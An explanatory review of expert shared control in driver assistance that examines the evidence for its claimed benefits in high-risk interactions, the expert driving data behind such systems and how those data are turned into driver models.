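# Expert shared control in driving assistance: models built from expert driving data and their performance in high-risk interactions

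## What expert shared control is and what is claimed for it

Expert shared control is driver assistance in which a model of a skilled driver steers or brakes together with the person at the wheel. Suppose a driver on a narrow street approaches a parked van that hides part of the pavement. Nobody is in sight, and the driver holds 30 km/h. A driving instructor would ease off, because a child could run out from behind the van. With expert shared control, a computer calculates the speed at which an instructor would pass the van and, because the car is going faster, brakes gently and early. The driver keeps steering and can brake harder at any time.

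Saito, Yoshimi and colleagues, in *Effects of a Driver Assistance System with Foresighted Deceleration Control*, tested such a system on public roads in Tokyo, at intersections where walls and fences block the view. They set the target speed at 8.36 km/h, the average at which professional driving instructors had passed one blind intersection. The car applies the stronger of the driver's and the system's brake commands, and cancels the accelerator while the system brakes, so the driver can then slow down more than the model would but cannot speed up. The low target speed shortens the stopping distance. If recognising a pedestrian takes 0.6 s and the car then brakes at 6 m/s², as Saito and colleagues assume, it needs almost 11 m to stop from 30 km/h but less than 2 m from 8.36 km/h. Inoue, Saito and colleagues (2019) tested a related system in the parked-vehicle case with elderly drivers, and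 added a force on the steering wheel that indicated a reference steering angle.

### How it differs from other assistance

In shared control, the driver and an assistance system act on the steering or pedals at the same time. *A Review of Shared Control for Automated Vehicles* (Marcano, Díaz and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea to Sheridan and Verplank in 1978. Researchers have since narrowed it, and the review adopts a version in which both sides act continuously, both sense the situation and respond to it, and either could do the job alone under ideal conditions.

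A warning leaves all the control with the driver. Lane departure warning is the usual example. The test car in Tokyo gave a warning, an icon and a sound, when it was 7.5 s from the blind spot, and braked at 5 s. One group of drivers got only the warning, without the braking, so they did not share control with the car.

Automatic emergency braking acts on the car without needing anything from the driver, but it acts late. Subaru has sold a version under the name EyeSight since 2009. Inoue (2017), in the doctoral thesis *Shared Control Based Driver Assistance Systems Using Active Chassis Control Systems*, cites a report that cars with EyeSight had about 60% fewer accidents, which makes it a strong alternative to newer forms of assistance. However, Saito, Mitsumoto and Raksincharoensak note in *Design and Evaluation of a Risk Predictive Brake Control* that emergency braking reaches its limit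 when something moves out suddenly from behind a parked vehicle. Inoue's thesis sorts driving by the time left before a collision and puts a zone of caution between ordinary driving and emergencies. In this zone, a careful driver slows down because something might happen. Passing a parked van that may hide a pedestrian is one example. In 2017 Inoue saw established products for ordinary driving, such as lane keeping, and for emergencies, but none for the zone of caution.

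In a full handover, which engineers call traded control, driver and automation take turns. The car drives itself until a takeover request signals that automation is ending, and the driver then has to take over every driving task at once. In the simulator study *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2021), drivers got the message "Autonomous driving ends. Please resume full control of the vehicle." The terms are not always used consistently. *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, a review by Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), swaps the 1978 definitions of traded and shared control, although elsewhere it too describes shared control as continuous and joint.

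Under supervised automation, the system steers and sets the speed while the driver watches. An example is a car that combines lane centring with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance to the car in front. The driver must keep watching the road with nothing to do with their hands and feet, and Wang and colleagues list boredom, distraction and over-trust among the results. They count adaptive cruise control on its own, with the driver steering, as shared control at the level of whole tasks, whereas Marcano and colleagues exclude such divisions of labour. The narrower usage fits expert shared control better, because when the driver steers and the car manages the speed, they never operate the same control together.

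Some systems share control only part of the time. Chen, Yamaguchi and colleagues built what they call an instructor-like assistance system for avoiding collisions, which intervenes only if the driver is handling a collision risk badly. The system resembles an instructor in when it intervenes, and it computes its control from a set of safe-driving constraints.

Shared control is "expert" when the system's input is derived from skilled drivers' data. A plain lane-keeping system may steer towards the middle of the lane. Marcano and colleagues observe that people usually cut bends, so such a system can push against a driver who is doing nothing wrong. A path based on human driving should cause fewer of these conflicts, and one based on skilled driving should also include habits like slowing for the van. This is the main reason to expect a benefit from an expert model, and it is a fair one. But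 a designer can also get a human-like path from average drivers, or a cautious speed from a formula. Saito and colleagues calculated a safe passing speed for their intersection from assumed values, including a pedestrian darting out at 3 m/s, and the result almost exactly matched the instructors' average. They were free to choose those values, so the match does not independently prove the formula, but it does leave open how much the recordings added.

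### The safety and workload measures

Most of the safety results in this field use time to collision (TTC), the gap to another road user divided by the closing speed. A gap of 20 m that closes at 10 m/s gives a TTC of 2 s. If the gap is not closing, TTC is infinite. Hayward introduced the measure in 1972, and it is still the most used of its kind, according to *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026). The minimum TTC is the lowest value in an event, so a higher minimum means a larger safety margin.

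A minimum is a single instant, and two further measures bring in duration. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review, defines both with the help of a threshold τ, for example 3 s. Time exposed TTC (TET) is the total time during which TTC is at or below τ. Time integrated TTC (TIT) also counts how far below it goes:

TIT = ∫ (τ − TTC) dt, over the moments when TTC ≤ τ.

The three measures can rank the same drives differently. Suppose TTC is 2 s for one and a half seconds in drive A and 1 s for three quarters of a second in drive B, and stays above 3 s otherwise. TIT is 1.5 s² in both. TET is twice as long in drive A, but drive B came closer to a crash. An experiment can therefore show an improvement in minimum TTC but none in TET or TIT.

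TTC also has limits that matter a good deal for high-risk interactions, meaning encounters that end in a collision unless someone brakes or steers soon. The simple ratio assumes that both road users keep their present speed, so when one car follows another 10 m behind at the same speed, TTC is infinite at the instant the leader brakes hard. The same TTC can also mean different levels of danger. A driver travelling at 10 m/s who is 2 s from a stationary obstacle and needs 1 s to react must then brake at 5 m/s², which is firm but possible. At 30 m/s, the same driver would have to brake at 15 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can deliver. According to the 2021 review, TTC also loses much of its validity at intersections and, without careful aggregation, in scenes with several road users. In the parked van example, TTC cannot be calculated until a child appears, because there is no gap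 to measure. The speed at which the car passes the van is more useful there.

Researchers often measure drivers' workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart developed at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. After a drive, the driver rates mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. NASA describes the overall score as a weighted average of the six ratings. Zhou and colleagues used an unweighted average, so their workload scores are not directly comparable with weighted ones.

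### What "control efficiency" could mean

Zhou and colleagues use the phrase "control efficiency" without defining it. It could reasonably mean how accurately and smoothly the vehicle moves relative to the driver's effort, and studies of related kinds of automation offer ways to measure all three.

Accuracy is measured by how far the car is to the side of the intended path and how far its heading departs from that path. *An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover* (2025) combines these two errors in one score with the car's sideways slip and the driver's steering angle, which represents effort. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) measures effort and smoothness by the driver's maximum steering torque (the turning force on the wheel) and the steering reversal rate. The reversal rate is the number of times per second that the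 driver changes steering direction, ignoring movements of 1° or less. The study also measures opposition between driver and system by multiplying their torques. The product is negative when they push in opposite directions, and this counts as conflict once the torques exceed 0.2 newton metres.

Inoue's thesis describes a trade-off between path tracking and interference with the driver. A stronger steering motor holds the car closer to the path but also opposes the driver's steering more. A single summed score can hide this trade-off, because a reduction in path error can offset an increase in driver effort. Inoue instead examined path tracking and torque interference side by side, which is better practice.

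Path error has another problem, specific to expert systems, because someone must choose the reference path. If the reference is the expert model's own path, a small error shows that drivers went where the system pushed them, and a system with any other reference starts at a disadvantage. A fair test requires a standard that comes from neither system, such as the lane edges or the clearance to an obstacle.

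### The claim and where it comes from

Zhou and colleagues make the claim for expert shared control in two sentences of their paper's introduction. They write that methods "often called expert shared control" use naturalistic driving data to model how experts drive, and that the aim is a high level of safety as well as control efficiency. They add that expert shared control "can have better performance for high-risk vehicle interactions" than other control strategies.

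This claim has three parts. The first is that the model is built from naturalistic driving data, meaning recordings of ordinary driving in real traffic with no task set by an experimenter, and that the recorded drivers are experts. The second is that the resulting system delivers both efficiency and safety. The third and boldest is that it outperforms other strategies when a collision is near. The words "can have" soften the third part considerably, because one favourable experiment would make it literally true. But a reader choosing between systems will take it to mean that expert shared control usually does better.

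Neither sentence has a citation. The sentence just before them does, but it makes a much smaller point, that researchers have also based shared control on an expert or reference driving model. The cited paper is "Adaptive haptic shared control in steering operation for curved path tracking assistance", by Shimizu, Inoue and Raksincharoensak, from FAST-zero 2019, a symposium on active safety. (The reference list reverses their given names and surnames.) Haptic means that the driver feels the assistance as a force on the wheel. Judging by its title, the paper is about following a curved path, a task that needs no other road user. It fits the sentence Zhou and colleagues cite it for, but it is the wrong kind of study to support a ranking of strategies in high-risk interactions.

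The claim appears in the paper's introduction as background, not as a summary of its own results. The paper's experiment compared shared control with a full handover. Its expert model was a recording of one experienced driver who drove under instructions, so the paper does not use naturalistic data in the sense given above.

### What evidence each part would need

To support the claim about its data, a study would have to show where the recordings came from and by what standard the drivers were experts. Years of driving are a weak standard. The recordings would also have to include dangerous moments, which careful drivers seldom get into. Staged driving data, in which drivers carry out a set task on a test course or in a simulator, can include emergencies on demand but are not naturalistic. The claim as worded does not address this difficulty.

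To show that a system achieves both efficiency and safety, researchers would need to measure both in the same drivers on the same runs, because it is easy to gain one at the expense of the other. A car that braked hard for every parked vehicle would keep large margins but be unpleasant to drive, and its driver might well start to resist it. Studies therefore need to report minimum time to collision (TTC) alongside path error, driver torque and conflict between driver and system.

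A claim that expert shared control is better depends on what it is compared with. If it outperforms unaided driving, that shows only that some assistance is better than none. If it outperforms a full handover, the benefit may come from sharing control, regardless of the model used. If it outperforms emergency braking, the reason may simply be that it acts earlier. To show that the expert model causes the benefit, an experiment has to include shared control without an expert model, using the same motors, control authority (the driver's and the system's shares of the final command) and timing, so that only the source of the system's input differs.

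Lee, Kim and Choi (2018) come close to this design in *Driving Skill Modeling Using Neural Networks for Performance-based Haptic Assistance*. They compared guidance from a model trained on five experienced drivers with guidance from a conventional controller and with no guidance. But the task was to stay in a lane at 60 km/h. The experienced drivers never braked while they were being recorded, so the model has no brake output. Lane keeping is also the most common task in the shared-control studies that Marcano and colleagues reviewed, so comparisons from dangerous situations are scarce. A direct test of the claim would compare the same three conditions in an event such as a car ahead braking hard or a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van. It would also need to report every crash, because the average minimum time to collision can rise even if a few drivers do worse.

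## Where the driving data come from and who counts as an expert

Published systems usually use either naturalistic recordings or expert drivers, but not both. Researchers who want skilled drivers recruit a few and give them a set task, while those who record ordinary traffic include whoever drives past, regardless of skill.

Zhou and colleagues recruited one driver with more than ten years' experience, told the driver how to drive, and kept the best of several drives. Inoue and colleagues (2017) recorded test drivers and driving instructors passing a parked vehicle. *Man-machine shared driving model using risk-response mechanism of human driver* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) instead used highD, a public dataset made from drone footage of German motorways filmed by researchers at RWTH Aachen University.

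Other researchers have studied careful driving on real streets. Shimosaka, Kaneko and Nishi (2014), in *Modeling risk anticipation and defensive driving on residential roads with inverse reinforcement learning*, modelled how expert drivers slow down in residential areas. Saito, Sugaya and colleagues (2021), in *A context-aware driver model for determining recommended speed in blind intersection situations*, used near-miss records, which cover the moments before a driver narrowly avoids a crash. The Tokyo University of Agriculture and Technology keeps a large database of such records from taxis.

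| Source of data | Who drove | How researchers chose them | Amount | Naturalistic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | One driver | Over ten years' experience | Best of several set drives | No |
| Inoue and colleagues (2017) | Four test drivers and instructors | Occupation | Seven runs each past a parked vehicle | No |
| Lee and colleagues | Five men aged 25 to 51 | 5 to 30 years' experience | 150 simulator drives each | No |
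| Shimosaka and colleagues | Expert and inexperienced drivers | Level of skill | 20 km of residential roads | Possibly |
| He and colleagues | Everyone passing six motorway sites | No selection | 110,000 vehicles in 16.5 hours | Yes |
| Saito, Sugaya and colleagues | Drivers in near-miss records | Kept events with enough time to react | Near-misses with cyclists at blind intersections | Yes, but only near-misses |
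| Tokyo near-miss database | Taxi drivers | No selection for skill | 110,000 events from over 200 taxis | Yes, but only near-misses |

The staged expert recordings are small. Inoue and colleagues had 28 runs past one kind of obstacle. Lee and colleagues had 750 drives, about eight hours in total, but each covered only 600 m with at most one bend. With so few drivers, it is hard to separate skill from habit. If an experienced driver tends to turn the wheel late, a model of that driver will too, and the recording does not show whether late steering is part of the expertise.

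Zhou and colleagues kept only the best drive, which removes mistakes and is sensible for a reference. But this choice also builds the researchers' idea of a good drive into the model and hides how much the same person varies between attempts. A system that treats a single drive as correct would probably push against some of the expert's other attempts.

The highD data, by contrast, cover many drivers but each only briefly. Drones followed 110,000 vehicles over a combined 45,000 km of motorway, or about 400 m per vehicle. This is plenty for studying how drivers in general react to the traffic around them, but too little per vehicle to judge a particular driver. He and colleagues extracted 13,095 lane changes and 15,234 stretches of car following from the data.

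He and colleagues counted driving as safe if it did not end in an accident, a weak standard that someone who follows too closely for 400 m without crashing would meet. They acknowledge that their model represents only average human driving, because they did not select the drivers, and they recommend using excellent drivers in future. Their system compares the driver's acceleration with the average response to a similar level of risk, and takes over part of the control if the difference is large in either direction. In principle, a careful driver, such as an instructor, who slowed down much more than most people would lose some control authority.

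The work by Shimosaka and colleagues is the best counterexample to this pattern, because it uses data from expert drivers on real streets. Whether the data are naturalistic depends on how freely the experts drove. People who drive for a study often follow a set route and know they are being recorded, so they may drive more carefully than usual. The data also cover only 20 km of road, and the resulting model predicts defensive driving but is not part of a system that shares control. The work shows that researchers can record experts outside a test course, but it is too small to support the claim in general.

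Some researchers use the word "naturalistic" more loosely. In *Open-Loop Naturalistic Driving*, Luster and Pitts set out to collect naturalistic data for the design of shared control. Their 16 participants were students who met four planned obstacles in a simulator. They were told to drive as they normally would, but also to drive at 60 mph or the posted limit and not to stop or overtake. By the usual definition, these data are staged. "Naturalistic" here seems to mean that people drove without automation. If Zhou and colleagues meant the same, their own recording would qualify, but the word would not mean that the data show how drivers behave in real traffic.

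### Whether experts drive more safely

"Expert" can mean someone who handles a car well, someone who anticipates danger, or someone who has gone many years without a crash. Researchers often use years of experience as a proxy for all three, although a driver can meet one of these definitions without meeting the others.

Experience seems to improve handling. *Effects of Driving Experience and Traffic Density on the Performance of Takeover* (Dai, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 novices and 25 experienced drivers in simulated takeovers from automation. In two conflict scenarios, the experienced drivers strayed less from their lane and had lower sideways acceleration. This supports using experienced drivers as a model for steering in takeovers, although steadier steering does not necessarily mean fewer collisions. Contrary to earlier findings, drivers took over significantly faster with 30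 vehicles per kilometre than with 10, so a recording from a nearly empty road may not show how quickly an expert would take over in traffic.

In *Validating a novel set of driving scenarios and measures for assessing driving*, Verschoor (2022) found no significant difference in vehicle control between 16 inexperienced and 13 experienced drivers who drove through bends, straights and narrowings in a Porsche simulator. A study with groups this small can reliably detect only large differences, of roughly one standard deviation, so it could easily have missed a moderate advantage for the experienced drivers.

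The clearer result in Verschoor's experiment is that the experienced drivers went faster than the inexperienced ones. They also braked more abruptly before bends. Two expert drivers, included as a benchmark, went faster still and took more of a racing line. Verschoor's explanation is that drivers set their own pace, so more capable drivers make the task harder for themselves by speeding up. If this is right, copying an expert's speed is risky, because the person receiving the assistance may lack the skill to drive with the expert's smaller safety margin.

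Shimizu (2022), in *Quantification of Risk Based on Collision Velocity with Pedestrians and Its Application*, cites studies of anticipation in which people judged photographs of traffic. Those who had been driving longer perceived hazards better and tended to choose lower speeds. This does not really contradict Verschoor's result, because a skilled driver has little reason to slow down for a bend with a clear view, but does have reason to slow down for a possible pedestrian.

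Shimizu also cites a comparison of instructors and ordinary drivers passing parked vehicles. The instructors allowed for a pedestrian stepping out by leaving plenty of room at the side or, where they could not, by slowing down enough. Slowing down also gives the driver more time to look, and the extra room makes it easier to see behind the vehicle and to steer away. When Shimizu asked about the rules instructors drive by, the answer was to keep to a speed and distance that allow the car to stop if something comes out.

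In Shimizu's recordings of ordinary drivers on a test course, some drivers steered around the parked vehicle but released the accelerator late or not at all, and therefore passed it too fast. Better steering would not have fixed this. Shimizu says that the right way to drive in such situations is not self-evident, and adopts the experts' anticipation as the target. This choice is reasonable because a driver who follows the instructors' rule can stop in time.

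It is harder to show that experts have fewer crashes. *Analysis of factors affecting crash under risk scenarios based on driver homogenous clustering* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses data from the 100-Car study, the first large naturalistic driving study in the United States, which followed 102 drivers in northern Virginia and Washington, DC, for a year. Zheng and colleagues could use crashes or near-crashes from 96 of the drivers. Drivers aged 18 to 22 made up 20% of these 96 but had 35% of their crashes and near-crashes. *Lane departure on combined curves* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites another study in which near-crash rates fell with age.

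However, the 100-Car figures do not fall steadily with age. The 11 drivers aged 53 to 57 averaged about three events each, but the eight drivers aged 38 to 42 averaged almost 14, close to the youngest group's 15. One or two people can dominate the average of such a small group, and these counts are not adjusted for how far each person drove. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also cite research that links declining perception and cognition in drivers over 65 to a higher risk of accidents. More years of driving are therefore not always better, and a minimum number of years mainly excludes beginners.

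Zheng and colleagues then sorted the 96 drivers into two groups by age, gender, driving behaviour and the share of their events that ended in a crash. Poor driving skill was a basic cause of crashes in one group, while traffic conditions and the drivers' awareness of safety had more influence in the other. This difference supports separating handling from anticipation, because a system that helps with steering would do little for a driver whose main problem is a lack of caution.

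Few people handle a car better than racing drivers, so they are a useful test of whether handling skill alone makes someone safe on the road. In 1974 Williams and O'Neill compared the road records of licensed American racing drivers with those of ordinary drivers. The racing drivers had more crashes and more speeding offences. They may also have driven further, which would explain some of the crashes, but the result does not support the idea that handling skill is enough.

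Distance also complicates the records of professional drivers. A taxi driver drives much farther than most private motorists, and so may have more crashes per year but fewer per kilometre. A clean record over a short period is weak evidence of good driving. The 100-Car drivers averaged less than one recorded crash in their year, so many would have had a clean year whether or not they drove well.

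The right expert therefore depends on what the system is for. An instructor is a good model for passing a parked van, where the main decision is to slow down before anything happens. A test driver may be a better model for a last-moment swerve. Choosing drivers by years of experience, as Zhou and colleagues and Lee and colleagues did, does not ensure that they are good at either task.

### Why ordinary recordings contain few emergencies

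Even with ideal experts, researchers would need to record for a very long time to capture many high-risk interactions. The 100-Car study covered 2 million miles and 43,000 hours of driving. After discarding incomplete records, Zheng and colleagues had 68 crashes and 760 near-crashes, in which a quick manoeuvre avoided a crash. That is one event per 52 hours of driving and one crash per 630 hours. The true rates are somewhat higher because of the discarded records, but a person who drives an hour a day would still go weeks between events.

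Experts who anticipate well should have even fewer crashes and near-crashes than the 100-Car drivers. If an instructor had them one tenth as often, researchers would need about 52,000 hours of instructor driving to collect 100 events, which is more than the whole 100-Car study recorded.

The events would also cover many different situations. The 100-Car drivers braked in 81% of the events, and the other 155 include those in which the driver did not react at all. A researcher modeling how people swerve around a pedestrian could use only a fraction of these 155 events, and most of those would probably come from drivers with no special skill.

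The other datasets have the same shortage. At the 100-Car rate, the 45,000 km in highD would include about a dozen crashes and near-crashes, though this is only a rough estimate because German motorways differ from the mix of roads around Washington. The 20 km of residential roads that Shimosaka and colleagues used would probably include none, unless the drivers covered them many times.

A model that imitates driving is likely to be least reliable where it has the fewest examples. In *Learning from Demonstrations of Critical Driving Behaviours Using Driver's Risk Field*, Du, Acerbo and colleagues discuss this problem in automated cars, where software plans the car's movements without a driver sharing control. They observe that planners trained by imitation generalise poorly to safety-critical situations, and that researchers rarely test them there. They add that performance can stop improving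 as training data are added. This is unsurprising if the extra data mostly show uneventful driving.

Staged emergencies are much quicker to collect. In the simulator experiment by Luster and Pitts, every participant met a deer that walked out from behind a stalled lorry. That produced 16 encounters in about eight hours of driving, whereas the 100-Car drivers had one crash or near-crash of any kind in 52 hours. Eight participants passed in front of the deer, seven passed behind it and one hit it. These recordings need careful handling, because averaging a path in front of the deer with a path behind it produces a path into the deer. The participants knew that obstacles might appear and that no real collision could happen, so their reactions may differ from those on a road.

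### What near-miss records add and distort

A near-miss database collects emergencies from real traffic. The Tokyo database has 110,000 events, more than 100 times as many as Zheng and colleagues had from the 100-Car study. The in-car recorders used for such databases usually save a short clip when the car brakes hard or is jolted, so researchers don't have to search through thousands of hours of ordinary driving. Shimizu describes one case from the database in which the driver passed a bus that had stopped for passengers, did not slow down enough, and almost hit a pedestrian, who might have been hit if they had stepped out slightly later. Researchers cannot safely reproduce such a moment with a real pedestrian on a test course, and drone footage of a motorway will not contain it.

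But a driver who had slowed down properly for the bus would probably not have needed to brake hard, so the recorder would have saved nothing. The database therefore leaves out much of the driving an expert model should copy. It also leaves out drivers who passed the bus too fast when nobody stepped out, probably the most common form of unsafe driving in this situation.

Saito, Sugaya and colleagues partly worked around the lack of good examples by using near-misses in which a cyclist crossed at a blind spot. They calculated how much time the driver had left to avoid a crash. They treated events with a larger margin as low-risk, meaning the driver had chosen an appropriate speed, and those with a smaller margin as failures. They then used the low-risk events to work out a recommended speed for each type of road environment.

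This approach applies the label "expert" to events rather than drivers. That makes good use of the data, but the time margin depends on the cyclist as well as the driver. A careless driver could therefore end up among the good examples, or a careful one among the failures, depending on how early the cyclist appeared. Even the good examples are all near-misses, so the recommended speed may be higher than an instructor would choose.

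The road features in the model also accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in speed (coefficient of determination 0.20). The average error was 6.54 km/h, which is large for a blind intersection, given that the instructors in the earlier Tokyo work averaged 8.36 km/h. The low coefficient does not rule out using the model to recommend speeds, since that does not require predicting what each driver did. But it suggests that the "appropriate" speeds reflected a good deal besides the road, possibly including habit and luck.

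Researchers also cannot tell from near-miss records alone which speeds are safest, because they need to know how many cars passed at each speed without incident. Suppose that 60 of 100 near-misses at an intersection happen at 30 km/h and 40 at 20 km/h. If three quarters of all cars pass at 30 km/h and the rest at 20 km/h, near-misses are twice as common per car at the lower speed, even though more of them happen at the higher speed.

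Taxi data have their own bias, because taxis spend much of their time in towns and often stop for passengers, but they could also help researchers find experts. If researchers recorded the same taxis continuously, they would capture uneventful driving as well as near-misses, and could identify drivers who rarely had a near-miss over a long distance on similar streets. Those drivers would have a better claim to be experts than people chosen for their years of experience, and their recordings would be naturalistic.

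## How recordings become a model of an expert driver

A recording shows what an expert did in the situations the expert met. Because no two drives are identical, an expert driver model must also produce a steering angle, pedal position or acceleration for situations that were not recorded. Researchers have done this by replaying the most similar recorded moment, fitting a map of risk to experts' paths, averaging drivers' responses to risk, and training neural networks. The choice of method matters most in emergencies, where recordings are scarcest.

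### Replaying one drive

Zhou and colleagues use their recording almost unchanged. During the drive they selected, they stored the accelerator and brake pedal forces and the steering wheel angle 20 times a second. When the system runs, it finds the stored moment closest to the car's current time and position and outputs the pedal forces and steering angle from that moment. At 50 km/h, the car travels only 0.7 m between stored moments, so a close match exists as long as the car stays near the expert's route and timing.

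Measuring distance in time and space together requires a conversion between seconds and metres. Zhou and colleagues do not specify one, and the choice can make a large difference. Suppose the expert drove at a steady 10 m/s and the car is now 50 m behind the expert's schedule. If one second counts as one metre, the nearest stored moment was recorded half a metre ahead of the car's position. If one second counts as ten metres, it was recorded 25 m ahead, and the system would start to steer into a bend 25 m too early.

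Replaying an expert's steering angle also does little to correct an error. If the car enters a bend half a metre too far to the left, it will stay roughly that far off, because the expert was in the right place and the recorded angle includes no correction.

The lookup does not account for other traffic either. It returns the expert's braking at the place and time where the expert braked, whether or not the car in front is slowing down. Zhou and colleagues told the expert to follow the lead vehicle at a steady, safe distance, and they do not report whether that vehicle braked hard in the selected drive. When the lead vehicle later braked at 9.8 m/s² in front of the participants, the model therefore contained either no emergency braking or the right response to one event at one place.

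The advantage of replay is that every output is something a skilled driver did, and anyone can check it against the recording. Replay suits a simulator, where the road and the lead vehicle can be the same every time.

### Fitting a risk potential

In 2017, Inoue and colleagues used their recordings of experts passing a parked vehicle to shape a risk potential, a number for each place on the road that rises near hazards. They gave the road edge and the parked vehicle a bell-shaped potential each. At a sideways distance y from the hazard, such a bell has the value

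U(y) = A exp(−y² / (2σ²)),

where A is the height at the centre and σ sets the width. The sum of the bells is a landscape with a valley between the parked vehicle and the opposite edge of the road. If skilled drivers balance the two hazards, their paths should follow the valley floor, where the sideways slope is zero. Inoue and colleagues therefore chose the bells so that this slope is as small as possible along the experts' paths.

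Suppose the vehicle and the road edge are 4 m apart and both bells have a σ of 1 m. If the bells are equally high, the lowest point between them is 2 m from each. If the experts leave 2.2 m beside the vehicle, the vehicle's bell must be about 1.8 times as high as the other. The experts' paths determine only this ratio. Doubling both heights does not move the lowest point, and setting both to zero removes all slope, so the designer has to set the overall height in some other way.

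Raksincharoensak (2016), in *Shared Control in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, describes how the same project turns the landscape into steering. At each time step, a computer takes several candidate yaw rates (how fast the car turns), predicts the path that each would produce, and adds up the risk potential along it. It then adds a penalty for abrupt motion and picks the candidate with the lowest total. In a simple form, the cost of a yaw rate r is

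J(r) = Σ U(Xᵢ, Yᵢ) + w r²,

where the sum runs over the predicted positions and w is the weight on smoothness. Equations for the car's motion convert the chosen yaw rate into a steering angle. The computer chooses a deceleration in the same way, by adding the risk along each predicted path to a penalty for braking, and converts it into brake torque. This is where the overall height of the landscape matters. If it is too low relative to w, the car turns too little and too late, however well the valley matches the experts' paths.

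Raksincharoensak compared the model's calculated speed and path with those of four experts passing a parked vehicle. Both stayed within one standard deviation of the experts' driving, which is good agreement for the situation the model was built for. However, the test is lenient because the standard deviation includes differences between the four drivers. The task was also only to pass the vehicle, so the comparison does not show how the model performs when somebody steps out.

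A bell that depends only on position also ignores how fast other road users are moving. *Accident-Driven Human-Like Trajectory Planning for Permissive Left Turns* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) illustrates the problem with a real crash in Shanghai. A driver turned left in front of an oncoming vehicle initially travelling at almost 65 km/h. Both vehicles braked hard but still collided, in a crossing area that a map marking only occupied places could have shown as free. The paper's proposed planner, designed for automated cars without shared control, adds a term for relative speed.

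In the second crash, a driver hesitated during a left turn and slowed from 17 to 8 km/h, and the car behind ran into theirs. A potential that covers only the hazards ahead would favour this kind of slowing. The designer therefore has to anticipate every relevant hazard, including those caused by cautious driving.

### Choosing a speed for a hidden pedestrian

A pedestrian who may be standing behind a parked van has no visible position on the map. Raksincharoensak gives such hidden road users a risk potential of their own, so that slowing down lowers the total cost even when the road looks clear. Physics sets a limit on the speed that is safe. The distance a car needs to stop is

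X = Vτ + V²/(2a),

where V is its speed, τ is now the time before the brakes act, and a is the deceleration. The first term is the distance the car covers during the reaction, and the second is the distance it covers while braking. Solving for the speed gives

V = −aτ + √(a²τ² + 2aX).

With 8 m to stop, a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking of 5.9 m/s², V is about 7.2 m/s, or 26 km/h. The car travels 3.6 m during the reaction and 4.4 m under braking.

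At a slightly higher speed of 30 km/h, the same car would still be moving at about 18 km/h after 8 m, because it covers more than half of that distance before the brakes act. The safe speed also depends heavily on the assumptions. It falls to about 20 km/h if the reaction time is 1 s, or if the reaction time is unchanged but braking is weaker, at 3 m/s².

The car must reach this speed before anybody appears. To slow from 40 to 26 km/h at a gentle 1.5 m/s², it must start braking about 24 m earlier. Experts' recordings are useful because they show how early skilled drivers slow down and which places they treat as dangerous. The formula gives the stopping distance without recordings, and it works just as well for speeds and distances that no expert has driven.

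### Mapping risk to acceleration

He and colleagues calculated the risk at each moment of their motorway recordings and then looked at how strongly drivers accelerated or braked. In their model, the risk that vehicle j poses to vehicle i is

R = (Qⱼ/Qᵢ) · (1/d) · exp(v cos θ) · L.

Here d is the distance between the vehicles and v is their relative speed. The angle θ is zero when vehicle j is heading straight for vehicle i, relative to i's own motion. The factor L reduces the risk from other lanes. For a vehicle in the middle of the next lane, it is 0.5 across a dashed line and 0 across a solid one. Q represents how much damage a vehicle could do:

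Q = T m [1 + 0.1 (s/120)²],

where T depends on the type of vehicle, m is its mass and s is its speed in km/h.

He and colleagues justify Q by kinetic energy, but a car's Q is only 10% higher at 120 km/h than at a standstill, so Q mostly reflects mass. Closing speed has a much larger effect because it is in the exponential. With speeds in metres per second, an increase from 5 to 10 m/s multiplies the risk by almost 150, whereas halving the distance only doubles it. The lane factor also fits some emergencies poorly, because a vehicle that crosses a solid line adds no risk until it is in the driver's own lane.

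The model adds up the risks from vehicles up to 150 m ahead and behind as vectors, which have a direction as well as a strength, so risks from opposite directions can cancel. If identical cars drive at the same distance in front of and behind the driver, and all three cars have the same speed, the total risk is zero, the same as on an empty road.

Because drivers respond with a delay, He and colleagues smooth the risk over the previous 5 s, the length that gave the highest average correlation with the drivers' acceleration. They weight the risk using half of a bell-shaped Hann window. If the weight is greatest for the present and falls to zero after 5 s, the smoothed value reflects a little under 40% of a sudden, lasting jump after one second. This response is reasonable for gradual changes on a motorway but slow for an emergency stop.

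He and his colleagues then fitted a surface that gives the average acceleration for each strength and direction of risk. They fitted one surface for following another car, and separate ones for preparing, carrying out and completing a lane change to each side. While following, drivers braked for risk ahead but hardly responded to risk from behind. Before moving left into the faster lane, they tended to stop accelerating if there was a vehicle ahead or behind in that lane. While changing lanes, they mainly braked for the vehicle ahead in the new lane.

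When a driver departs too far from this surface, the system blends in the output of a separate car-following formula, for which He and colleagues set the desired speed and assumed braking limits by hand. The recordings therefore affect when the system helps but not what it does, so recording better drivers would improve the timing of the help without making the assistance itself more expert.

### Training a neural network

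Lee and colleagues trained one neural network for steering and another for the accelerator, without specifying a formula for either skill. Each network receives the current angle of its own control, the car's speed, its rate of turning, its engine speed, and the distance to the road edge in five directions, from 30° left to 30° right. The distances are converted so that nearby edges have larger values. Each network also receives four earlier values of each quantity, at intervals of 0.2 s, for a total of 45 inputs. It then predicts the angle that an experienced driver would choose 0.2 s later.

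The network has four layers between input and output, with 32, 24, 16 and 8 units. Training adjusts the connections between the units to bring the predictions closer to the recorded angles. Lee and colleagues stopped once the error was below 1.0% for steering and 4.5% for the accelerator. They then recorded the same five experienced drivers on a longer, more winding course, where the error was 1.55% for steering and 2.18% for the accelerator, as a share of the range the drivers had used in training.

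Those errors are small, but the network's task was easier than driving. At each moment, it received the car's actual position and the driver's recent movements, and predicted only 0.2 s ahead. A steering wheel usually moves little in that time, so repeating the current angle would often be nearly right. The errors were significantly larger for novices, which suggests that the networks had learned something specific to the five experienced drivers, whether skill or habit.

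A more serious problem for high-risk interactions is that the networks receive no information about other road users, so a pedestrian in the lane would not change any of the distances. The networks also have no brake output.

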